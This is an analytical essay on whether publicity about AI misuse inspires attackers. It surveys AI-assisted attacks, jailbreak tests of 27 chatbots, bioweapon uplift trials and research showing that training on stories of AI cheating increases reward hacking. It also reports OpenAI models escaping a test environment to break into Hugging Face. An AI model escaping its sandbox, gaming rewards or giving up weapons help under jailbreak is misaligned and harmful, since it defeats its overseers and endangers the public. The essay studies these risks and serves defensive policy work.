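Police can sometimes recover a lone attacker's chats, which ought to make it easier to trace where an idea came from. The first widely reported American case came on 1 January 2025, when a soldier who had used ChatGPT while preparing blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. HSToday's *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot* lists him among AI-linked attackers. The local sheriff told reporters that he knew of no earlier case in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build such a device.

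In May 2025 a 25-year-old man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. An FBI affidavit said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users by February 2025, so he could easily have turned to a chatbot without any news story to suggest it. He could also have got the idea from the Las Vegas coverage four months before the bombing, but the first explanation is simpler.

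His motive seems to have had nothing to do with AI. He believed that people should not be brought into the world without their consent, which explains why he chose a fertility clinic, and prosecutors accused a man who shared these views of sending him materials. The chats are good evidence that he used AI. To show that publicity led him to use it, investigators would need evidence such as a search for the Las Vegas case shortly before he first asked about explosives.

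A 2025 arrest in the Indian state of Gujarat is even less informative. Police detained a doctor who was carrying raw material for ricin and had alleged links to Islamic State's Afghan branch. A chat log could show whether he had used AI, but not why he chose ricin. Militants had tried to make it in London in 2003 and in Cologne in 2018, before anyone could ask a chatbot about it. He could also have come across the idea through his medical training or his alleged contacts in Islamic State.

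According to the German broadcaster DW, a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto. This does not establish where he got the idea for the attack.

The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, alleges in a lawsuit that Google's chatbot Gemini directed him to attempt a mass-casualty attack at Miami International Airport in 2025, The New Republic reports. If the allegation is true, the idea came from the chatbot, and a researcher who checked only what Gavalas had read in the news would miss it. But the family has an interest in this explanation because it is suing the company. A full chat log would be better evidence than the complaint because it would show whether Gavalas or Gemini raised the idea first.

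### Copying or independent invention

Coincidental resemblance between an attack and a published scenario is especially likely with AI, because thousands of people have the same tools and want the same things from them, so several will often invent the same scheme. One way to test for copying is to check whether criminals were using the scheme before the scenario was published, as they were in three well-known cases.

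| Idea | Publicised case | Earlier use by attackers |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot for criminals | WormGPT, July 2023 | The same product, on sale by June 2023 |
| Malware that consults an AI model as it runs | PromptLock, August 2025 | Malware reported in Ukraine in July 2025 |
| AI agents that carry out most of a break-in | Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | A spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 |

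WormGPT, a chatbot that its seller advertised as having no ethical limits, became famous after the security company SlashNext wrote about it in July 2023. The seller closed it the following month and complained about the media attention, so publicity may have helped end it. But imitators had already appeared, including FraudGPT, which was on offer within weeks of the first stories. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks described newer products that used the WormGPT name but ran on ordinary commercial and open models.

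Sellers' reuse of the name WormGPT is much better evidence of copying than a similar function would be, because many people might independently decide to sell a criminal chatbot, but they would not all choose the same name. The sellers who reused it expected it to attract buyers, and press coverage had made it valuable. This does not show that the coverage increased crime. Some of these products were probably scams, which left the criminals who bought them with less money for tools that worked. Other criminals may have bought WormGPT instead of another tool, which would be displacement rather than additional crime.

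The publicity about PromptLock concerned a crime that had not happened. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware is a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Researchers at New York University then explained that PromptLock was their prototype. They had uploaded it to a public service that checks files for malware, where ESET found it. By then journalists around the world had reported that someone, possibly criminals, had built AI-powered ransomware.

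PromptLock could have given criminals the idea, but they could also have got it elsewhere. A month before PromptLock was publicized, Ukraine's computer emergency response team had described malware that used a language model to generate commands during an attack, so its makers could not have got the idea from the PromptLock coverage. To link a later criminal program to PromptLock, an investigator would have to find something arbitrary that the two share, such as an unusual error or a piece of the prototype's code. Use of an AI model would not be enough, because the program's developers could have got that idea from the Ukrainian case or thought of it themselves.

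The third and most recent case began in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a security test escaped their test environment and broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Biasini commented that only malicious intent was missing and that attackers would supply it in time. On 25 September, a hacker released AI agents that tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at about 100, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). This order of events is consistent with the hacker copying the July incident. But a year earlier, Anthropic had caught a state-backed group using Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign, which it publicised in November 2025. The hacker could have got the idea from reports of either incident, or from using a coding agent for ordinary work and noticing what else it could do.

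A criminal who used an idea before it was publicized did not need the publicity, but later attackers may each have found the idea in a different way, including through the publicity. WormGPT, for example, came before the coverage, and its imitators exploited that coverage.

### Why growth in AI-assisted attacks is not evidence of influence

The security company CrowdStrike counted 89 percent more attacks by adversaries who use AI in 2025 than in 2024, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Warnings multiplied over roughly the same period and have continued since. In June 2026 an alliance of intelligence agencies said that AI models capable of overwhelming government and business defences were months away (Regan, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, 2026). That summer more than 100 signatories issued an open letter on the same danger (CBS News,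 *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026). The overlap in timing does not by itself show that the warnings led to more attacks.

But AI models also became much better and easier to get. Better models lead to more attacks, because criminals find them useful, and to more warnings, because experts find them alarming. Attacks and publicity would then rise together even if criminals never read the news. Attacks also cause publicity, which explains part of the connection.

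The experts Forlini interviewed explain the growth without mentioning publicity. Jessica Ji, of Georgetown University, attributes it mainly to tools that are much better at coding and can now operate other software. Attackers can also download open-weight models, which cost less to use. The September hacker spent about $5,000 on AI, or roughly $50 per successful break-in, a price at which many criminals would want to try it.

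Criminals would first have to learn that break-ins cost so little, though, so publicity could still matter. They could learn the price from an article that reports 100 successful break-ins at $50 each, but not from a vague warning. Righetti assumed an effect of this kind when he doubled the attempt rate for most groups in his AI scenario. The data on cyberattacks are consistent with that assumption, but equally consistent with criminals discovering the improvement for themselves.

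CrowdStrike's figure may not reflect an increase in the total number of attacks. If 100 criminal groups each carry out 10 attacks a year, and the number of groups using AI rises from 20 to 38, attacks by AI-using groups rise by 90 percent, from 200 to 380, while the total stays at 1,000. Some counts have had more serious problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why 'AI-Powered' Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* criticises a report by MIT's Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, which drew on more than 2,800 incidents and claimed that AI was behind about 80 percent of ransomware attacks. MIT withdrew the report in response to heavy criticism of that claim.

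Sean Lawson, a communication scholar, argues that people with a message to promote exploit this kind of ambiguity, and he accuses influential commentators of blurring fact and fiction to raise fear. *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) examines an October 2026 post by the AI critic Gary Marcus, which announced that American banks were "taking hits from AI agents" and listed several recent reports of cyberattacks. One item was a report that more AI agents were gaining access to bank accounts. That increase could include agents that customers had sent themselves, so it does not measure attacks.

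In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) makes a broader complaint about AI companies that rehearse for a catastrophic cyberattack and brief members of Congress about it. He says that journalists treat the scenario as evidence of the threat, and that people worry because serious people are worried. He adds that companies' threat intelligence can also serve as marketing. He cites a 1996 RAND exercise in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks. Iran and the United States are now at war, and Lawson considers cyberattacks the least effective part of Iran's response so far.

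Lawson accepts that planning for disasters is sensible, and a company's commercial motive does not make its report false. One hacker's AI agents did break into about 100 companies in the weeks after 25 September. Lawson's criticism is more useful as a warning about double counting. If a scenario prompts news stories, and analysts then cite those stories as signs of a growing threat, they count the same concern several times. A researcher who compared the number of stories with the number of reported attacks could find a strong correlation largely because people were repeating each other.

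One event partly separates the effect of publicity from the effect of access. According to the security vendor Brightside, Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Most criminals therefore heard about a new capability they could not yet use. If attempts at the kind of attack described in the announcement had jumped within days, the new model itself could hardly have caused the increase. This test would still be imperfect, because other models kept improving and the announcement also prompted defenders to look for attacks they might previously have missed.

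### Records that could settle the question

The most useful data are the dated prompts that AI companies hold. A researcher could choose a publication that introduced a distinctive idea on a date criminals could not have predicted, then count requests related to that idea in the weeks before and after. The researcher would also count requests related to a similar idea that got no publicity, to allow for changes in the models.

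Suppose requests for the publicised idea rose from 40 to 100 a week, while requests for the comparison idea rose from 40 to 80 because a better model had just come out. Publicity would account for about 20 of the 60 additional requests for the publicised idea. Without the comparison, all 60 would have been attributed to publicity.

Many of those requests would come from journalists, students and security staff. Jetter had the same problem with searches about al-Qaeda, where curiosity and sympathy were hard to tell apart. Counting only accounts that a company later banned would remove most of the innocent users but add another problem, because the company's staff will look harder for a new kind of misuse they have just read about. Companies could avoid this by applying one fixed test to stored prompts from both periods.

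Even a large company might have too few cases to detect an increase. Anthropic's 832 banned accounts come to about 69 a month. If one in 20 normally tried a particular kind of attack, the company would expect three or four such accounts in a month, and would need to see at least eight to be reasonably confident that the increase was not due to chance. A study could detect a large effect on a common cybercrime this way, but would be very unlikely to detect one on biological attacks.

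Dated forum posts and searches would help to establish who had an idea first. If a forum member links to an article and asks how to do what it describes, that is the kind of evidence the Palm Springs chats lack. Interviewers could also ask offenders when they first thought of using AI, what they had recently read or watched, and who taught them. Juelich's interviews already come close to this, and it would be especially valuable to ask the people who trained Boko Haram the same questions.

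These records are scattered. According to HSToday's account of lone attackers, counterterrorism authorities have no established legal route to the chats on companies' servers. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, says in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) that evidence is split among companies, intelligence agencies and independent researchers. She proposes a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine it. The centre would be designed partly to avoid publishing details that might help attackers, so it might not be able to publish what it learned about whether publicity inspires them.

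## What published AI demonstrations and test results gave away and what they changed

We can check what published AI demonstrations and test results contained and what companies and governments did after them, but we can't yet tell which ones attackers have read. The best-known examples run from a chemistry paper in 2022 to a British test of hacking ability in December 2026.

### A drug company's toxic molecules

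In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that designs drugs with AI, to talk about how someone might misuse its methods. To prepare, its scientists had their software, MegaSyn, propose toxic molecules instead of medicines. It produced 40,000 in less than six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Some were known chemical weapons, and many others were new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent.

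The scientists and two arms control specialists published a short paper about the experiment in March 2022 but left out the details of the method. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented it as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, recalls that the journal's editor and reviewers cut still more from the paper after he and his co-authors had censored it themselves.

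What remained could have given an attacker little technical help. Similar software was already freely available, and nobody had made or tested any of the new molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in drug design, says the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such software, but did not show that the molecules were toxic. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, told Scientific American that what seems possible in theory has often failed in practice.

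The idea itself was a more serious disclosure. Specialists can learn from a warning because they may not have considered how people could misuse their field. The MegaSyn team had worked on computer models of drugs and toxicity for decades, but wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us" before the invitation. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* notes that the conference's speakers often start thinking about misuse when they receive an invitation. If an invitation can give the idea to people with the right skills, so can a news story. Someone already looking for a weapon, though, might have thought of it sooner than people trying to cure diseases.

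The paper got officials' attention. Ekins's team spoke to the White House's science office the same month, and later to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials. He also lists a call from the FBI. In June he received an invitation to a workshop in The Hague on AI in chemistry. OPCW (2023), a report by the international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, records that workshop as a joint event with European Union funding. Such events usually take more than three months to arrange, so the paper may have affected who spoke there more than whether it took place.

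Ekins's list is mostly talks, meetings and interviews, and includes no new rule resulting from the paper. He has since asked whether the work "should have even happened". Withholding the method may now protect less than it did in 2022. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a new test of whether AI agents can re-create a biological tool from the partial information its developers release. If they can, publishing the idea may also give away the details the developers withheld.

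### A box of test tubes at the White House

In 2023 Kevin Esvelt, an MIT genetic engineer, asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. The New York Times reports that it gave accurate instructions and told him which materials to buy. He put the unassembled ingredients into test tubes, and in April the biochemist Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, took them to a meeting with White House officials.

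At first, the demonstration reached almost nobody beyond its intended audience. The public learned of it more than a year later from Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), which did not name the pathogen. By then a would-be attacker could have read many other warnings that chatbots might help with biology, so the story added little beyond a memorable image. The box was what Bostrom calls an evocation hazard, but its vividness also made it useful. Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* reports that it alarmed officials and made them aware of the danger.

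It did not permanently fix the chatbot. In 2026, ChatGPT discussed details of the same virus after reporters used a well-known way around its safeguards. The officials at the meeting could propose rules but could not change OpenAI's product.

### The chatbot transcripts of April 2026

The New York Times obtained more than a dozen chatbot conversations from scientists who had tested the systems. Its story named some of the chatbots and described the kinds of help they had given, from obtaining materials to planning an attack. The scientists withheld the most sensitive parts. David Relman could not name the chatbot he had tested because of a confidentiality agreement, and Esvelt considered some of his conversations too dangerous to share.

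The story did not give readers a recipe to follow, but they could have learned from it what sort of question was worth asking. Several passages went beyond a general warning by mentioning particular approaches. Readers did not need those details to understand that the chatbots' safeguards had failed.

The companies denied that the chats could have enabled harm. OpenAI said that one of them did not "meaningfully increase" anyone's ability to cause it. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an enormous difference between plausible text and what someone would need to act. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven outside experts, who were divided. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University found some of the strategies creative and realistic. Jens Kuhn, who has worked in one of the most secure American laboratories, thought the logistical advice could help skilled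 biologists, because they often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist, compared a virus to a Swiss watch that no amateur could take apart and reassemble, but he too worried about experienced people.

If the companies are right, publishing the chats gave attackers little, but the story made chatbots seem more useful for attacks than they were. Al-Qaeda's Zawahiri took up the same kind of exaggeration in 1999. If the scientists are right, the warning was more valuable and the withheld details mattered more. The specific examples are the hardest part of the story to defend in either case, because they helped either to exaggerate the danger or to add to it.

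### A public ranking of 27 models

*AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), by the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, reports a more systematic test of chatbots, in which 27 models responded to almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist uses of AI. The models fully refused 57 percent of the requests. The organisation judged that about a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. In another 15 percent of cases, the model first refused but then supplied the material. Two models with their safety training removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

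The announcement left out the requests and the answers, so it contains no instructions for an attack. But it identified the safest and least safe models, the subjects on which their safeguards were weak, and a change in wording that raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent. Developers need these details to improve their models, but attackers can use them the same day to choose a chatbot and phrase a question. The organisation could have published only the total refusal rate, which would have been enough to warn the public, and sent the rest to the developers first, as software researchers do. This would not have helped with models that people have already downloaded.

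The one-third figure is also only indirect evidence of uplift, because graders compared texts and nobody tried to carry out the advice. But each request was a single question in English with no follow-up, and a persistent user would probably get more. Tech Against Terrorism funded the test itself and offers to work with developers on the problem, so it too has some interest in the result.

It is too early to say what the ranking changed, but a similar test gives some idea of how companies respond. SOFX, a news site, reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had tested ten chatbots by posing as teenagers who were planning violence. Several companies disputed the findings or said they had updated their products since the test. Companies update chatbots constantly, so the publicity may not have prompted those updates. Finding out would require both a repeat of the same test and the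 companies' records of why they made each change.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the cost of a break-in

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, to help them fix their software. Attackers could not use the model, but they learned that others could probably build one with the same hacking abilities. That would have mattered most to governments and companies able to do so.

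In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had a head start of about two months.

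Their repairs came from early access and did not strictly depend on publicity. Anthropic could have given the same organisations the model in secret, just as it could have reported the weakness in the HAWK signature scheme privately. But dozens of organisations would have struggled to keep the secret, and those outside the programme would have had no warning to patch faster. The announcement's own contribution is whatever these outsiders did in response, which nobody has measured.

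On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published more precise figures in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The network was simulated, so the results did not expose a weakness in any real company.

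The price could tempt attackers, since a successful break-in would cost less than $1,700 at the institute's median even if real defenders stopped nine attempts in ten. But a criminal with an ordinary account could not count on the same result, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The low price was not new either. The hacker who released AI agents in September had spent even less on each successful break-in.

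Defenders get more from the figures. The institute first saw a model beat its small, weakly defended network only in April, so a company could see how quickly its defences had to improve. The results also support OpenAI's decision to give both models its "Critical" rating for hacking, which outsiders would otherwise have had to trust. The institute published the results four days before the time of writing, too recently for anyone to have observed an effect on attacks or defences.

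### How much uplift lay behind the biological warnings

To find out what a person could do with a chatbot's answers, researchers have to watch people try. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, which took place in the summer of 2025, the same summer a chatbot gave Relman its plan. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

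Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that used harmless materials to simulate making a virus. Nobody taught them how to use the equipment. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

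The difference on the main measure could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. Combining all five, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

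So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The trial is a better test of the threshold in Righetti's model, which was an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus. A standard calculation from the counts in the table puts the true effect of AI between a fall of about 10 percentage points in the completion rate and a rise of about 7. A 10-point gain is therefore unlikely for the AI models tested and for people like these participants, most of whom were undergraduates.

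The trial did not test everything that alarmed Relman. It supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and it did not cover planning an attack or releasing anything. It also provides little evidence about experts, the group that worried Kuhn and Palacios. In a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, explains that trials with experts would be much harder to run because there are fewer experts to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

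AI helped far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks where a comparison was possible. Almost 90 percent of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. In 2025, the warnings about knowledge were therefore well founded, but those about laboratory work had much less support.

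That may no longer be true, because the trial's models are now more than a year old. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks and concluded that some failures came from bad advice. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group who asked for the right materials, and 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan, so the success rate among people with such a plan was 41 percent.

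Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. A new trial might well find more uplift, but better plans would not necessarily double the number of successes, because the 29 people who found a workable plan despite poor advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory than the rest. Nobody has published a trial of similar size with the newer models. Righetti recommends running a trial about every six months, since developers released four leading models during this one. This trial cost $1.9 million, and he considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

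### Whether a failure deters attackers and a success invites them

An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of publishing Hong and colleagues' study and authorised its publication. In principle, the result could have made attacks less likely. Someone who expects a chatbot to give him a virologist's skills would learn that 144 of 153 people failed to complete the core tasks, despite having a fully equipped laboratory. If, as Righetti argues, how often people attempt attacks depends on how likely they think they are to succeed, this should deter some of them.

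Another reader could be encouraged by the same paper, because five beginners with no AI completed the core tasks in eight weeks, which may be more than he expected. Anyone who had not thought about it could also learn from the paper that governments worry about novices making viruses, so even a reassuring result can be an attention hazard. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the research team's summary for the public, reports both that AI gave no significant advantage and that the trend was positive, so readers could remember whichever finding they preferred.

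Researchers have measured the reactions of only forecasters and experts. Parry and colleagues asked 77 of them to predict the result, and their median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would finish, about five times the actual figure. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median risk estimate for 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

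Attackers might respond in the same direction as forecasters, but they have different goals and probably read different things. A determined attacker may assume that he is more capable than the average volunteer. He may also expect the next model to be better, and by late 2026 he could have found specialists who agreed with him. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. This warning is useful to defenders, but an inexperienced attacker could also learn from it that his inexperience may matter less than he thought. Any deterrent effect of the trial therefore probably faded within months.

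A published success should stay in people's minds longer than a published failure, because later research rarely makes a demonstrated ability disappear. Terrorists' preference for proven weapons also suggests that successes matter more to them than failures do. But none of the successes described here was a real attack. MegaSyn produced a list, Esvelt's ingredients were never used, and the AI Security Institute's models broke into a simulation. No study has compared the number of attempted attacks before and after any of these publications. For biology, there would be too few attempts to compare.

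Reassuring results can also weaken defences. If officials lowered their estimates by a third, as the median forecaster did, they might postpone a law that later models would make necessary. Righetti advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since the filters that block dangerous biology probably took months to build.

### Which safeguards the publicity brought about

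The clearest improvements came after experts privately reported specific weaknesses and companies changed the relevant parts of their products. The company that employed Relman added safeguards after his test, though he thought them insufficient. Esvelt says that Anthropic changed Claude's filters to refuse questions about one threat to agriculture, although reporters still got some details from the company's systems. Neither change required press coverage, but companies may take private reports more seriously when they know that a dissatisfied tester could go to the press.

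Government action is harder to attribute. Several policies came soon after a publication, and each has at least one other plausible cause.

| Change | Earlier publicity | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023: a presidential order calls for DNA screening | Esvelt's demonstration in April | Experts had asked for screening for decades |
| April 2026: Google says its newest models refuse some of the scientists' requests | Questions from The New York Times | The chats came from an older model, and newer ones may already have refused |
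| June 2026: a presidential order sets up voluntary reviews of new models | The Mythos announcement in April | Officials may have reacted to the ability itself |
| July 2026: a new policy restricts dangerous research on pathogens | The transcripts and an open letter | An order from May 2025 had required it |
| August 2026: the White House rebuilds its biological defences | The same transcripts and letter | Earlier cuts had left obvious gaps |

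The 2023 order is the most likely case of a demonstration producing a large benefit. It told the government to develop a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which companies had until then done voluntarily. Bloomberg's account of alarmed officials makes it plausible that the demonstration with the box of test tubes helped bring this about. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a federal advisory board and other experts had long recommended compulsory screening, and that the health department had issued guidelines in 2010. The demonstration could have moved screening up the agenda or strengthened the order's wording, but the idea was already established. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so anything the demonstration added had little more than a year to take effect.

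The order of June 2026 gives a better clue about timing. It lets developers offer new models to government agencies for a review of up to 30 days before release. According to the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things (2026)*, versions of the order had been circulating for two months, since about the time of the Mythos announcement. The review covers hacking but not biology, which is consistent with Mythos having prompted it. The newspaper published its transcripts in late April, when drafting was already under way, and the White House evidently did not widen the review in response. But the government might have written the same order after a private briefing on Mythos, so the timing cannot separate the effect of the publicity from that of the model.

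The July policy is the weakest case. Nextgov/FCW's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that it fulfils an order Trump signed in May 2025, before Relman's story or the 2026 letters. Publicity might have led to the passages on AI, but those are limited. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains that the policy applies when researchers plan to make or modify a dangerous agent that resulted from computational work, and treats purely computational research differently. An experiment like MegaSyn's, which was entirely computational, would probably fall outside the policy even if it concerned biology.

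In August the White House was trying to rebuild its biological security staff after its own cuts. As many as 30 people had worked on the subject there at the end of Joe Biden's presidency, but the cuts removed much of that expertise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officials increasingly feared that AI would make deadly pathogens easier to create. Months of public warnings may well have contributed to that fear, although officials could also have formed it from their own briefings and tests. If the warnings did bring the staff back sooner, their benefit was only the extra months of protection, since the team had existed before the cuts.

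Publicity may still have been useful, since policies usually have several causes and a vivid demonstration can decide when an old proposal succeeds. But the documented changes are mostly orders, plans and filters, and nobody has measured their effect on the risk of an attack. If publicity raised attempts by a tenth, these changes would have to cut risk by 9 percent to offset the increase, and no one can say whether they did.

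### Open letters and the companies that sign them

Two open letters in 2026 disclosed less than any of the tests. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, together with AI leaders from Microsoft and Meta, warned that AI could help people make biological weapons and called for more safeguards. The letter made this claim more credible to would-be attackers, because people who build AI are more persuasive about it than a novelist would be, but it gave them no information about how to make such weapons.

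A month later, Axios' *AI titans' biggest private fear* gave a more dramatic account, describing a deadly pathogen as the risk that AI leaders mention most in private. It called the scenario unlikely but set out in four steps how it might happen. The steps contain no technical instructions, but they are more specific than necessary for a call for safeguards.

The article also cites a survey in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 12 percent. The survey covers many dangers besides engineered plagues, and its definition of catastrophe includes $100 billion in damage even if nobody dies. Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a 0.3 percent chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. A hurried reader could mistake the 12 percent for the chance of an engineered plague, which could do harm if an attacker's decision depends on how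 likely he thinks success is.

The signatories of the August letter on cyberattacks included AI developers, banks, insurers and many firms that sell security products. They asked organisations to fix known weaknesses, security companies to share information, governments to pay to protect essential services, and AI developers to support defenders (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale*). The letter included no deadlines, spending pledges or measurable targets. It disclosed no method that an attacker could use, and most of the weaknesses it described were old ones that criminals already exploited without AI.

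Critics such as Sean Lawson say that warnings like these serve the companies that issue them. The signatories plainly have something to gain, since security firms sell protection and AI developers sell models to both worried and curious customers. Calling a model dangerous also advertises its power. Strict rules might hurt smaller rivals or the developers of free models more than they hurt the largest companies.

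The companies' replies to The New York Times fit this suspicion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in January that biology worried him more than any other risk. When reporters showed Anthropic specific conversations with Claude, the company said the conversations fell well short of what an attacker would need. A firm that wanted to seem powerful and blameless would say both things, but so would an honest firm that thought its current model was fairly safe and feared the next one. The statements alone therefore don't show whether the suspicion is correct.

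Independent evidence is a better guide than motive, and it has supported some of the companies' claims and cast doubt on others. Epoch AI confirmed part of what Anthropic had said about Mythos and questioned the rest. The British institute's results supported OpenAI's rating of its own models. The laboratory trial found less uplift in 2025 than most experts had expected, but the companies had a stake in that result too, because a finding that chatbots don't help novices benefits the companies that sell them. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The researchers registered their plan in advance and assessed the results without knowing who had used AI, which would have made it difficult to steer the outcome.

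What a company gives up is also informative. Anthropic kept Mythos from most customers while the danger seemed greatest, which presumably cost it sales, even if the announcement was good advertising. The signatories of the August letter asked governments to spend money but did not promise to spend any themselves.

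## AI models that learn from published accounts of misuse

A newspaper story can inspire an attack only if an attacker reads or hears about it. Publicity about AI could also have an effect without any human reader, because developers train AI models on huge amounts of text from the internet. Researchers who studied newspapers and films did not have to consider this possibility.

Training on published text could change how a model behaves or what information it can provide. A model trained on thousands of stories about AI systems deceiving people might become more likely to deceive people itself, even if none of the stories explains how. Training on laboratory manuals might improve the advice a model gives an attacker, even if the model has no tendency to misbehave. In Bostrom's terms, the stories resemble an idea hazard and the manuals a data hazard, although a model, rather than a person,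 is learning from them.

Researchers can study how published accounts of misuse influence AI models more directly than they can study imitation among people, because they can train one model on these accounts, train another without them, and compare the two.

### Documents about cheating

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by cheating, for example by hiding a phone's faults in a review because the grader wants a positive one. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) tested whether reading about this behaviour makes a model more likely to do it. The team, at Anthropic, used a chatbot to write two sets of documents. One set claimed that Claude always cheats when it can, and the other that it never does. Neither set included demonstrations of cheating. The researchers then trained several models on one set or the other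 and gave them tasks where they could score well by cheating.

The largest model's rate of cheating rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent after training on the documents that said Claude cheats, and fell to 3.5 percent after training on the other documents. A version of Claude Haiku, a smaller model, changed similarly. Another model showed no increase, and the researchers could not explain why.

The documents that described Claude as a cheat totaled 149.9 million tokens (words or parts of words), but most of the change happened within the first 59 million, or about 44 million words. That is equivalent to nearly 15,000 blog posts of 3,000 words each. The researchers also put all the documents at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from ordinary text. This probably gave the documents more influence than if they had been scattered across the internet. Hu and colleagues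 call the work preliminary and see no immediate danger in it for current models.

After pretraining, developers use post-training to teach a model to be helpful and to avoid harmful behaviour. Hu and colleagues found that realistic post-training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as deception and tampering with the test. Small increases in milder cheating remained, though some could have been due to chance.

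Post-training may have hidden part of the effect without removing it. In another experiment, the researchers took models that seemed normal after post-training and rewarded them for cheating. They all cheated more, but those that had trained on the documents about Claude cheating were much more likely to reason explicitly about how to maximise their reward.

### Adding and removing stories about AI

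Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further by training models from scratch on different amounts of writing about AI. They gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers or users would want, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The researchers had written documents about some scenarios but not others. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

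| Training text | Scenarios in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
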